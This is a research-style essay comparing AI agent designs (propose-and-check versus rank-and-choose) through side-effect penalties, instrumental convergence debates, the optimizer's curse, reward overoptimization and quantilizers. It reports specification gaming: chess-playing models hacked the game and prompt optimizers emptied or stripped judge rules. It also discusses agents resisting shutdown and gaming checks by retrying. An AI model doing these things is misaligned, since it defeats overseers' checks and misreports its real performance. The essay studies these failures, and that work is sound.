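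*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, measures how many situations an action puts out of reach compared with the baseline. Deleting the backups scores badly because afterwards nobody can get back to a situation in which a lost file has returned. Alex Turner worked on the same problem before he wrote his essays against grading plans. In 2019, he and his colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which gives the agent a set of test goals and measures how much an action changes its ability to achieve them. In simplified form:

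adjusted score(a) = score(a) − λ · Σᵢ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(nothing)|

Here Vᵢ(a) is how well the agent could achieve test goal *i* after action *a*, and λ sets how heavily side effects count.

Suppose the test goals on the server are to load pages quickly, to find out who changed a file, and to restore a lost file. If the agent does nothing, it scores 90 out of 100 on its ability to achieve each goal. Clearing the cache lowers the score for loading pages by 10, and compressing the logs lowers the score for finding out who changed a file by 5. Deleting the audit logs lowers that same score to zero, and deleting the backups lowers the score for restoring a file to zero. The scores come from the original evaluator.

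| Action | Score | Total change | Adjusted, λ = 2 | Adjusted, λ = 5 | Adjusted, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Clear the cache | 55 | 10 | 35 | 5 | −145 |
| Compress old logs | 60 | 5 | 50 | **35** | −40 |
| Delete audit logs | 120 | 90 | −60 | −330 | −1,680 |
| Delete backups | 400 | 90 | **220** | −50 | −1,400 |

With λ at 2, the agent deletes the backups. At 5 it compresses the logs instead, even though nobody told the evaluator that backups matter, and at 20 it does nothing. The designer still has to choose λ well but needn't choose the test goals as carefully, since Turner and his colleagues found that randomly generated ones worked in small simulated worlds.

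The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from giving itself administrator rights. But if the disk is about to fill up and crash the server, the formula treats compressing the logs as a large side effect, because doing so preserves abilities that the agent would lose by doing nothing. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not penalize the compression.

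Bengio and colleagues also use the inaction baseline in their 2026 guardrail, but there the designers specify the harm. The guardrail compares the odds of that harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if the answer is withheld. In the server example, the harm could be permanent loss of data. If the chance of loss is 1% when the agent does nothing and 20% when it acts, the odds rise about 25-fold, from 1:99 to 1:4. The guardrail takes the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 3.2, and blocks the action if the result reaches a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues warn that the method assumes withholding is the cautious choice. A self-driving car on a motorway, for example, cannot safely switch off its controller.

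All these measures need two predictions, one for the action and one for doing nothing. A propose-and-check agent can produce both by running its world model twice. These measures are a good reason to compare an action with inaction, but they don't require a long list of options.

### Where the guarantees stop

A proof of safety is a proof about the world model, so it may not hold in the real world if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps guarantees real-world safety with a probability of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that probability is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

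Errors in the world model can also undo the advantage of asking. In the folder example, suppose the model wrongly assigns a 99.9% probability to the folder being a duplicate. Deleting it now has an expected value of 9.89 and asking has 8.99, so the agent deletes it without asking. Wang and colleagues note that planning can make matters worse by favoring actions whose results the model overestimates.

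Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The first reply is persuasive. The second shows only that such a model could exist inside a dangerous system, but people would still need one they could read and check.

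The written objective is just as hard to get right. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harmful event to the designers, and they say that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a limit on guardrails that decide whether to run a program. When "dangerous" depends on what the program does, no algorithm can block all the dangerous programs and only those, and no finite blacklist can block them all. The proof doesn't rule out a guardrail that also blocks some safe programs, such as a verifier that rejects everything it cannot prove safe, but users of that verifier lose the useful work it rejects.

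The most practical difficulty is that most working agents don't have these parts. Developers train a language model end to end, and Bengio and colleagues point out that it doesn't separate its knowledge into causes and effects. A developer can ask it to list options, predict their results and score them, which looks like explicit comparison, but the same network does all three steps. If it mistakes the only copy of a folder for a duplicate, it will propose deleting the folder, predict no harm, and give the plan a good score.

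Developers can add a separate world model to such an agent, but *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more on its predictions didn't steadily improve safety. They can also put fixed rules in ordinary code outside the language model, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) recommends. A rule that refuses every command to delete from the backup folder works whatever the network predicts. But each rule covers only one kind of requirement, and it is unclear whether the existing kinds meet companies' needs in practice.

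## The view that the danger lies in the plans, however they are chosen

A rule that protects the backup folder works because someone knew in advance what the agent might damage. Nobody can write a full set of such rules for a task that has never been done, and some researchers think the worst danger comes from tasks like that. They think almost any series of actions powerful enough to achieve something extraordinarily hard is dangerous in itself, so they don't expect it to matter much whether the agent ranks its options or takes the first acceptable one.

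This view is common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Rob Bensinger summarized it in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, and Bensinger has in mind AI systems that can do science at least as well as people.

### A plan drawn at random

Bensinger uses "plan" for any sequence of actions that pushes the world toward a state that is hard to reach. His example of a hard goal is fast whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain that runs at high speed. The thought experiment goes like this:

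1. Take every plan that anyone could write down in some formal language.
2. Keep only the plans that would succeed in producing fast whole-brain emulation.
3. Draw one at random, giving more weight to some lengths of plan than to others.
4. Press a button that carries it out.

Bensinger expects that pressing the button would very probably kill everyone. He accepts that some successful plans are harmless but thinks the vast majority are not. The task is so hard that a plan usually has to acquire enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Plans are also more likely to succeed if they gather resources and remove threats. For example, a plan for a ten-year project is more likely to succeed if it prevents anyone from switching the project off in the second year. People are a threat because they could build a rival AI system, and a plan could also use their food, water and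 land, and even the atoms in their bodies, as resources.

Steps like these are called *convergent instrumental strategies* because they help with almost any goal. In the thought experiment, the plan comes from a lottery. Nothing compares options, and no agent has a badly chosen objective, so Bensinger concludes that the danger is in the task itself.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a similar argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a dialogue that the LessWrong writer Raemon based on a real conversation between them. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the promising plans acquire resources, and most of those do so in ways bad for people. This is because specifying everything that people care about takes far more detail than specifying a plan that pursues a goal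 effectively.

### What follows for the two designs

If a propose-and-check agent can produce whole-brain emulation, its actions together make up a successful plan, and if Bensinger is right, most successful plans involve acquiring resources and resisting interruption. If the agent can't do the task, it is safe only because it is weak, and an equally weak compare-and-rank agent might be just as safe.

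Bensinger's argument applies only when the goal is so hard that harmless plans are rare. There are plenty of harmless ways to free 50 GB on a server, so weak agents can still be useful.

The check could reject any plan that seizes resources, but only if people can identify those plans and have time to review enough of them. Raemon considers this problem for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. People could read the oracle's plans and refuse the harmful ones, but they might not be able to tell which are harmful, and they might have to read a huge number before they found a good one. One participant in the discussion gave the example of a person who needs ten hours to judge each plan when only one in 100 million is good. Finding the first good plan would take about 100,000 years.

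Another participant was more optimistic because a network could learn to imitate people's judgments and learn from near misses. In an earlier experiment, an AI system learned to do a backflip from people who only said which of two attempts looked more like one. The first participant agreed this would help but doubted it would be enough. If an agent solves problems by gathering power, it probably does so because gathering power works, and training it to stop might make it much worse at solving them.

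Nate Soares of MIRI pointed out that for many hard tasks, nobody can write the whole plan in advance. In biology, the next experiment depends on the results of the last one, and a plan that covered every possible result would be impossibly long. A short plan has to include something like "do some science and digest the results", and then something has to do the digesting. Soares therefore thinks that an oracle can respond to such a task in only four ways:

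- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of time or memory.
- It gives a plan that involves running some other reasoning system, which people then have to make safe.
- It asks for observations as they come in and suggests one action at a time, and people may not understand why.

An oracle that works in the last way is much like a propose-and-check agent. Neither writes out a full plan, so a check may cover only one step. Renting more servers might pass, and so might copying the agent's files to a second data center in case the first one fails. Together, these steps make the agent hard to switch off. The check would catch this only if the world model predicted far enough ahead and the evaluator rated the result as harmful.

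Soares granted that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to find a cure for cancer without such a reasoner.

### Which plans would a trained network propose?

Alex Turner, who had argued in 2022 against agents that aim at high ratings, replied to Bensinger in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). He uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI system chooses its next action. Turner points out that "most successful plans are dangerous" has no definite meaning until someone says how likely each plan is. Drawing plans at random is itself a way of choosing them, and no real agent has to choose that way. An AI system averse to lying will choose different plans from one that hates people.

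A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that *D* of the successful plans are dangerous and *S* are safe, and that the proposer is *w* times as likely to suggest any particular safe plan as any particular dangerous one. Then

chance that a successful plan is dangerous = D / (D + w · S)

In an invented example with 990 dangerous plans and 10 safe ones, a random draw (*w* = 1) is dangerous 99% of the time, while a proposer with *w* = 1,000 suggests a dangerous plan 9% of the time. If a harder task has a million dangerous plans for every safe one, the same proposer suggests a dangerous plan 99.9% of the time. A good proposer can therefore protect people on one task and fail on a harder one.

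According to Turner, the world determines the *alignment tax*, which is how much an agent lowers its chance of success by insisting on a safe plan:

tax = best chance of success with any plan − best chance of success with a safe plan

For a goal like torturing everyone forever, no safe plan exists, so the danger is in the task. If a safe plan works as well as any other, the danger comes entirely from how the agent chooses. Between these extremes, a safe plan exists but works less well, and the agent's way of choosing determines whether it accepts the lower performance. A propose-and-check agent with a strict check would accept it and fail more often. Turner thinks someone could still reasonably conjecture that training an AI system hard for success will, by default, make it choose dangerous plans.

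One commenter defended Bensinger by comparing plans to gas particles. If two equal containers of gas are joined by an open door and you close it, you almost certainly won't trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. In principle, you could move the door up and down so quickly and precisely that particles passed in only one direction. But anyone can predict, without knowing much about you, that you will fail. The commenter claimed only that Turner hadn't ruled out that AI is like this. On this view, Turner shows that Bensinger's argument is incomplete, but its conclusion could still be right.

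The best reason to think AI is different is that developers train language models on human writing. People who want to cure cancer usually apply for grants and run clinical trials, and a network that learned from them will tend to suggest the same. Critics who commented on Bensinger's essay added that training favors some kinds of solutions over others, rather than picking at random among all the networks that could do a task, and that human data pushes it toward human-like solutions.

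Bensinger had anticipated part of this. He wrote that a network could become very good at imitating people without thinking like them, just as a program doesn't need to be a cloud to predict clouds. He also doubted that training on human behavior would be enough for novel science, where almost everything we want from the AI system is unlike its training.

For familiar tasks, the critics have the better argument. When a task goes beyond anything people have done, the agent has no complete human plan to imitate. If developers then reward it for whatever works, they may weaken its preference for human-like plans. But many new achievements combine familiar steps, such as running experiments and writing code, and a proposer could remain human-like in each step even if the combination is new. So the critics' reply may still hold for some unprecedented tasks, but it is much weaker for those that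 need a strategy no person has used.

Another commenter questioned whether an agent must pursue one fixed goal throughout a long task. Someone who cleans a kitchen for five minutes has the same goal throughout, but someone who spends months looking for a job may want a different job by the end. If an AI system's goals also changed in response to people, it might not complete a dangerous plan. This could also work for unprecedented tasks, but the designers would have to make the goals change in the right direction.

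### Chess, cancer and the Riemann hypothesis

The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what would happen to Wentworth's argument if we replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, starting with beating a chess grandmaster and moving on to writing a Shakespeare-level poem, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and, eventually, taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess, because programs already beat grandmasters without hurting anyone. Ngo was willing to grant that it works for taking over the galaxy, but he asked why curing cancer should be more like that than like chess.

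One answer was that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. AlphaZero searches only legal moves, and its designers could state exactly what counts as winning. The online encyclopedia Arbital contrasts this kind of program with a mind that can reason across domains and see that a good move wins a game, that winning games wins a tournament, and that the prize money pays for a rental car to drive to the supermarket for milk.

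A system that can reason about everyday life as well as chess can also look for ways to win outside the game. One commenter imagined an oracle that gives whatever advice is most likely to beat a grandmaster. It advises the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that his opponent knows about his affair, and he loses on purpose.

Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, found that some AI models told to beat a strong chess engine often hacked the game instead of playing normally. Schneier, in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, quotes one model's reasoning that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". So AlphaZero's harmlessness doesn't show that chess is a safe task for every AI system. AlphaZero compares a huge number of options, but all of them are chess moves. The language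 models could do more than make chess moves, and they cheated even though they acted one command at a time. This fits the view that how an agent chooses matters less than what it can do, although the models may have compared several options in their reasoning.

Ngo also guessed that Wentworth's argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the work toward the right approach and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

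Nobody had done this before, so Ngo's reply holds for at least one task that people had not achieved. However, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't require changing anything in the outside world, and a computer can check whether it is correct. Most ambitious tasks lack these advantages. A cure for cancer, for example, has to work in human bodies, and no program can certify that it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, saw the proof as a warning. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including building better AI.

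In the debate that led to Raemon's dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that a large amount of *consequentialism* (choosing actions for their results) is very dangerous. They disagree about how much of it hard tasks require. Ngo notes that people took over the world before they proved the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped them more for building civilizations than for mathematics. The first AI systems to do groundbreaking science might have the opposite strengths. Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence and the ability to pursue goals in the world are too closely linked for that. The 2026 proof supports Ngo's view for mathematics, but it doesn't show whether an AI system could cure cancer without also becoming good at gaining power.

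### The questions that divide the three views

The disagreement about which design is safer depends largely on these factual questions:

- Does choosing by score drive an agent to extreme actions, even when its evaluator is usually right?
- How much does comparing more options improve on the first suggestion of an experienced proposer?
- Does a network trained to propose a single action search through alternatives internally?
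- Which design makes it easier to predict what an agent will do?
- Which design makes it easier for people to notice a harmful action and stop it?
- Which design can people trust more in a novel situation, unlike those the agent learned from?

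## How choosing by score leads to extreme actions

An evaluator can be right on average and still be badly wrong about the action that an agent chooses. This problem affects both designs, and one simple model covers them. For every action, let

score = true value + error

The error is positive when the evaluator overrates the action and negative when it underrates it.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest score turns out worse than its score on average, even if the evaluator has no bias. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the evaluator scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is zero on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An agent that picks the highest-scoring option and takes that score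 at face value therefore overestimates the option's value by 0.85 on average.

The general proof is short. Let *a* be the option with the highest score and *b* the option that is really best.

1. The score of *a* is at least as high as the score of *b*.
2. Which option is really best doesn't depend on the errors, so the score of *b* is, on average, its true value.
3. The true value of *b* is at least as high as the true value of *a*.

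So the score of *a* is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

If the options are equally good, the gap grows with their number, averaging 1.54 standard deviations for ten options, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.85 for ten thousand. It shrinks when some options are clearly better than others. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and the average gap is 0.54. When they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time and the average gap is 0.07. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007, after a reader found that the original paper had greatly understated the problem.

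However, an action can fall short of its score without being harmful. Suppose that true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best estimate of an action's true value is then half its score. Best-of-100 picks an action with an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. Best-of-10,000 picks one with an average score of 5.45 and an average true value of 2.72. Half of the apparent benefit comes from error, but the agent still does better by comparing more options. Choosing by score becomes dangerous when the very highest scores are mostly due to error.

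### What a check does to the base distribution

A propose-and-check agent also chooses by score, because its check accepts only actions that score above some threshold. Suppose it works like this:

1. Draw an action at random from the base distribution.
2. If its score reaches the threshold, take it.
3. Otherwise, drop it and draw again.

Let P(a) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution, and let *q* be the acceptance rate, the share of the proposer's suggestions that pass. If *a* passes, the agent takes it on the first draw with probability P(a), on the second with probability (1 − q) · P(a), and so on. Adding these up gives

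chance of taking *a* = P(a) · [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = P(a) / q

The check removes the actions that fail and makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before, where q is the fraction of suggestions that pass. If 80% pass, no action becomes more than 1.25 times as likely.

This gives a way to measure *selection pressure*, or how far choosing by score shifts an agent's actions away from the base distribution. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the factor by which each action's probability changed, averaged over the actions the agent now takes. Here the factor is always 1/q, so the divergence is log(1/q), or 0.22 when the acceptance rate q is 80%.

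Klein's fire commanders start with the most typical action instead of drawing one at random. An agent that does the same reaches a rare action only after every more typical action has failed, so modeling its choices as random draws overestimates how often it would take a rare and disastrous action.

The acceptance rate *q* depends on the situation as well as the threshold. In the server example, *q* falls from 100% to 15% with the check unchanged once the cache is empty and the logs are compressed, because only the two harmful actions still pass. The agent then deletes the backups in a third of runs, up from 5%.

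Designers can prevent this by limiting the number of draws. If the agent may draw at most *k* actions before it stops and asks someone, no action becomes more than *k* times as likely as it is in a single draw, whatever the acceptance rate. With a limit of two draws, the agent in this example deletes the backups in about 9% of runs and reports that it couldn't free enough space in 72%.

### Comparing more options adds pressure

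The formula for best-of-n in the server example holds for any top-scoring action with probability *p* in the base distribution:

chance of taking the top-scoring action = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is never more than *n* times *p*, and for a rare action it is very close to that. The divergence from the base distribution is

log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this well-known formula is in general only an upper limit. It can be far too high when a few actions have much of the probability. On the server, for example, best-of-1,000 almost always chooses to delete the backups, an action that originally had a probability of 5%. The divergence is therefore about log 20, or 3.0, while the formula gives 5.9.

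Suppose one disastrous action has a base probability of 1 in 100,000 and the evaluator mistakenly gives it the highest score. The table shows how often different agents would take it.

| Agent | An action becomes at most … times as likely | Divergence | Chance of disaster per decision | Chance over 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer with no check | 1 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| Check that 80% pass | 1.25 | 0.22 | 1.25 in 100,000 | 12% |
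| Check that 1% pass | 100 | 4.6 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.6 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| Best-of-10,000 | 10,000 | 8.2 | 9.5% | practically certain |
| Search through every action | 100,000 (for this action) | 11.5 | Certain | Certain |

A strict check is about as dangerous here as a long list of options, and in this respect the two designs differ only in degree. If the designers raised the threshold until only the disastrous action passed, the propose-and-check agent would keep drawing options until it found that action, and so would behave exactly like an agent that searches every option for the highest score.

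Even the lenient check isn't safe over a long period, because the disastrous action passes it. The risk stays below 1% over 10,000 decisions only if the proposer suggests that action less than about once in 1.2 million proposals.

Comparing more options is sometimes safer, though. Suppose the disastrous action scores just inside the top 1% of the proposer's suggestions. An agent that takes the first suggestion in the top 1% will choose it 100 times as often as the proposer suggests it. An agent that picks the best of 1,000 suggestions will choose it only about 4% as often as the proposer suggests it, because at least one of the others nearly always scores higher. Comparing many options is therefore most dangerous when the worst errors have the very highest scores.

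### How rare and how large the errors are

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when high scores stop being a sign of high value. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Here too, the score is modeled as the true value plus an error. One version of the model considers all actions that score above a threshold, which the paper notes could describe an agent that picks acceptable actions at random, like the propose-and-check agent above.

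The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* increases. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. A normal distribution is light-tailed, while the distribution of wealth is heavy-tailed. If two strangers together own a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

A very high score could come from a fairly high true value plus a fairly large error, or from a single enormous error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when errors are independent of true values, the result depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors have light enough tails and true values have no upper limit, an option's expected true value keeps rising as the minimum score it must reach rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, an enormous error eventually becomes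 the likelier explanation for a high score. The expected true value then falls back to the average of the distribution the options are drawn from, so the agent gains nothing by choosing high-scoring options.

An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. True values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Evaluator A adds a normal error of the same size to every score. Evaluator B is exactly right about 9,999 suggestions in 10,000 but overrates the other one by 100. (B's errors have a maximum, so they aren't strictly heavy-tailed, but they have the same effect over this range.)

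| Share of suggestions that pass | Average true value with evaluator A | Average true value with evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 2.64 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 3.06 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 0 |

Evaluator B is better until the check accepts only one suggestion in 10,000, and then everything that passes is an error. Designers who tested B on 300 suggestions would have a 97% chance of finding no errors.

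In this example the overrated actions are no worse than average, because the errors are independent of the true values, but on the server they are much worse. Deleting the backups frees so much space because it destroys so much data, so the destruction causes both the high score and the harm. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the errors don't seem to be independent in practice. When they aren't, choosing by score can be much worse than picking at random from the proposer's suggestions.

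As a safeguard, developers who train a language model to earn high scores usually add a penalty for diverging from the original model. Kwa and colleagues' main result is a proof that this safeguard can fail if errors in the score are heavy-tailed. The model can then earn an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small divergence by producing a vastly overrated response very occasionally, while its true value stays no better than before.

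A small divergence can still allow a large increase in the chance of a disaster. An agent that behaves normally 99% of the time and takes the disastrous action the other 1% has a divergence of only 0.06, less than the 0.22 for the check that 80% pass. But the disaster is 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution, compared with 1.25 times under the check. For rare disasters, the largest factor by which any single action becomes more likely is a more useful measure than the average over all actions.

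Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict how much people would like a response. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot with one of them. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, though one set for random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for overrated text and found only modest gains, from text that the chatbot would almost never write. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they are weak evidence about actions as rare as 1 in 100,000, and future evaluators may have heavier tails.

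### What happens when true value can be measured

Researchers usually can't measure the true value of a response, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a substitute. They treated one reward model as the gold standard and used its judgments to train other reward models, the proxies. They then selected responses by proxy score and checked what happened to the gold score. It rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

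gold score = d · (α − β · d), where d = √divergence

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimization past that point is *overoptimization*. Training a model against the proxy with reinforcement learning also made the gold score rise and then fall, but this required more divergence.

*Inference-time reward hacking* is the same problem in an agent that selects among responses without further training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. True value rises until the score reaches about 0.92, then drops to zero. On a scale where the best action is worth 1, a single draw has an average true value of 0.19. The average peaks at 0.68 when the agent picks the highest-scoring of 12 or 13 draws, and falls to 0.27 with 100.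 Beyond 156 draws, the agent does worse on average than if it had taken its first draw without looking at the score. With 1,000 draws the average true value is 0.03, although the score of the chosen response keeps rising as draws are added.

By the same formula, a propose-and-check agent gets 0.23 if 80% of suggestions pass the check, 0.78 if 10% pass and 0.16 if 1% pass. In this example, both designs do better with some selection but worse with too much.

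Khalaf and colleagues then tested real text, in one experiment using 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post written by a language model. They made the score equal to the true reward except at the top of the scale, where they reversed it so that better summaries got lower scores. As *n* grew, best-of-n improved and then got worse. They compared best-of-n with *soft best-of-n*, which picks among the *n* draws at random but favors higher scores. Even with only the top 5% of scores reversed, a well-tuned soft version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws.

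In a more realistic experiment, they trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons from a gold reward model and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, 25% of the training labels were noisy. The rise and fall in true reward was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. With some proxies, though, the true reward fell from the first extra draw, and in a few cases it fell or stayed flat and then rose.

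The researchers' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of actions with measured true values to find the number of draws at which true value peaks. Measuring true values is practical for summaries, but a sample of a few thousand actions would probably not include the disastrous one, so the algorithm could return a number that is far too high.

A recent theory explains how the safe amount of selection depends on the evaluator's training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain in true value is roughly proportional to

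√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons that trained the evaluator and *K* is the divergence from the base distribution. In their simplified model, each response has an independent value, and the evaluator knows something only about responses that appeared in a comparison. There are at most 2*M* of these, so further selection can't find anything better than the best of them.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted very well. It implies that designers should let *K* grow only as fast as log M, and that gains grow slowly with more data. If 1,000 comparisons support a certain gain, doubling that gain would take about a trillion.

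### Revising an action until it passes

The 1/q limit holds only if a rejected action doesn't influence the next one. But Klein's commanders often modify a flawed action and simulate it again, and many language-model agents also revise their work after a failed check. If the agent knows why the check rejected its action, it can tailor the next version to pass the check.

Suppose 80% of suggestions pass immediately and the rest come back with the message "not enough space freed". If one in five revisions proposes the disastrous action, the agent takes it in 4% of decisions. That is 4,000 times as often as the proposer alone would take it, even though the acceptance rate for first suggestions is still 80%.

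An agent that keeps retrying can also get a bad action past a check by chance, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If the check wrongly passes a bad action 5% of the time, and rewording the action gives it a fresh chance, at least one of ten attempts will pass about 40% of the time.

Revision can also make an action safer. When the commander at the highway sign switched from the harness to the ladder belt, he avoided the harm he had predicted. A revision that only rewords the plan or raises its evaluation score does not prevent the harm.

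Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes automated loops that revised prompts to raise an evaluator's score, in systems that reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code. Most of the evaluators were language models. In one early prototype, an optimizer repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5, and the loop kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a reference set. One rewrite replaced all the scoring rules with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the model's answers and silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the empty instructions.

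In another case, a software bug had labeled some contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses but the judge marked it wrong, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In a third case, the optimizer added certain keywords to every explanation because they led the judge to give higher scores. This raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems.

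These loops apply the same kind of pressure, although they don't choose a single action as a server agent does. Wahi's later system allows at most three attempts after each kind of rejection. The optimizer retains earlier objections during those attempts, which Wahi warns can teach it to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. A language model's approval therefore can't override the fixed rules written in ordinary code. In about fifty rounds, these rules and other automatic tests rejected or reversed 13 changes, one of which had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The test sets had only 9 to 100 cases, so these figures don't show how common such failures are elsewhere.

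### Quantilizers

If both strict checks and long lists are dangerous, designers could set the amount of selection directly. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed doing this with a *quantilizer*, which ranks actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, and picks one of those actions at random in proportion to its base probability. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

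The propose-and-check agent produces the same distribution when it draws options until one passes. But a quantilizer has a fixed *q* and an adjustable threshold, so a hard situation doesn't make it more selective. If every option is bad, it picks one of the less bad ones, unless the designers also give it a minimum score.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, so the following holds for any harm that the score ignores:

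expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the base distribution / q

A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore do at most ten times as much expected harm as an agent that follows the base distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same worst-case limit gets a higher expected score. The limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but a hard search for the highest score might end up choosing only among bad apples.

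Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) about an agent that chooses among situations instead of actions. The agent explores, then settles in a situation picked at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If only a small fraction of situations give false rewards, it loses little on average.

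*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned its score by leaning forward. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which instead learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximizing agents in all three tasks. The most selective quantilizer also did much better in the hopping task than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

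Carey also showed that the guarantee holds only if the effects that the score leaves out are never extremely good, though they may be extremely bad. Otherwise, large hidden benefits could offset large hidden harms in the base distribution, and a quantilizer might discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. If the hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

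Even when the assumption holds, a quantilizer reproduces the faults of its base distribution. If the proposer suggests deleting the backups 5% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer may delete them in half of all runs. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trustworthy distribution would come from. Human behavior is one candidate, but a quantilizer based on it helps least with tasks that people can't do. If one in a billion human-like plans would cure a disease, the quantilizer has to be selective enough to find such a plan, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the harm of the base distribution.

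In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) include quantilizers and best-of-k agents among the decision-makers that tend to seek power, because for most possible goals these agents favor outcomes that keep many options open. Their analysis assumes that the quantilizer's base distribution treats every outcome as equally likely. A quantilizer whose base distribution was learned from careful people might behave quite differently.

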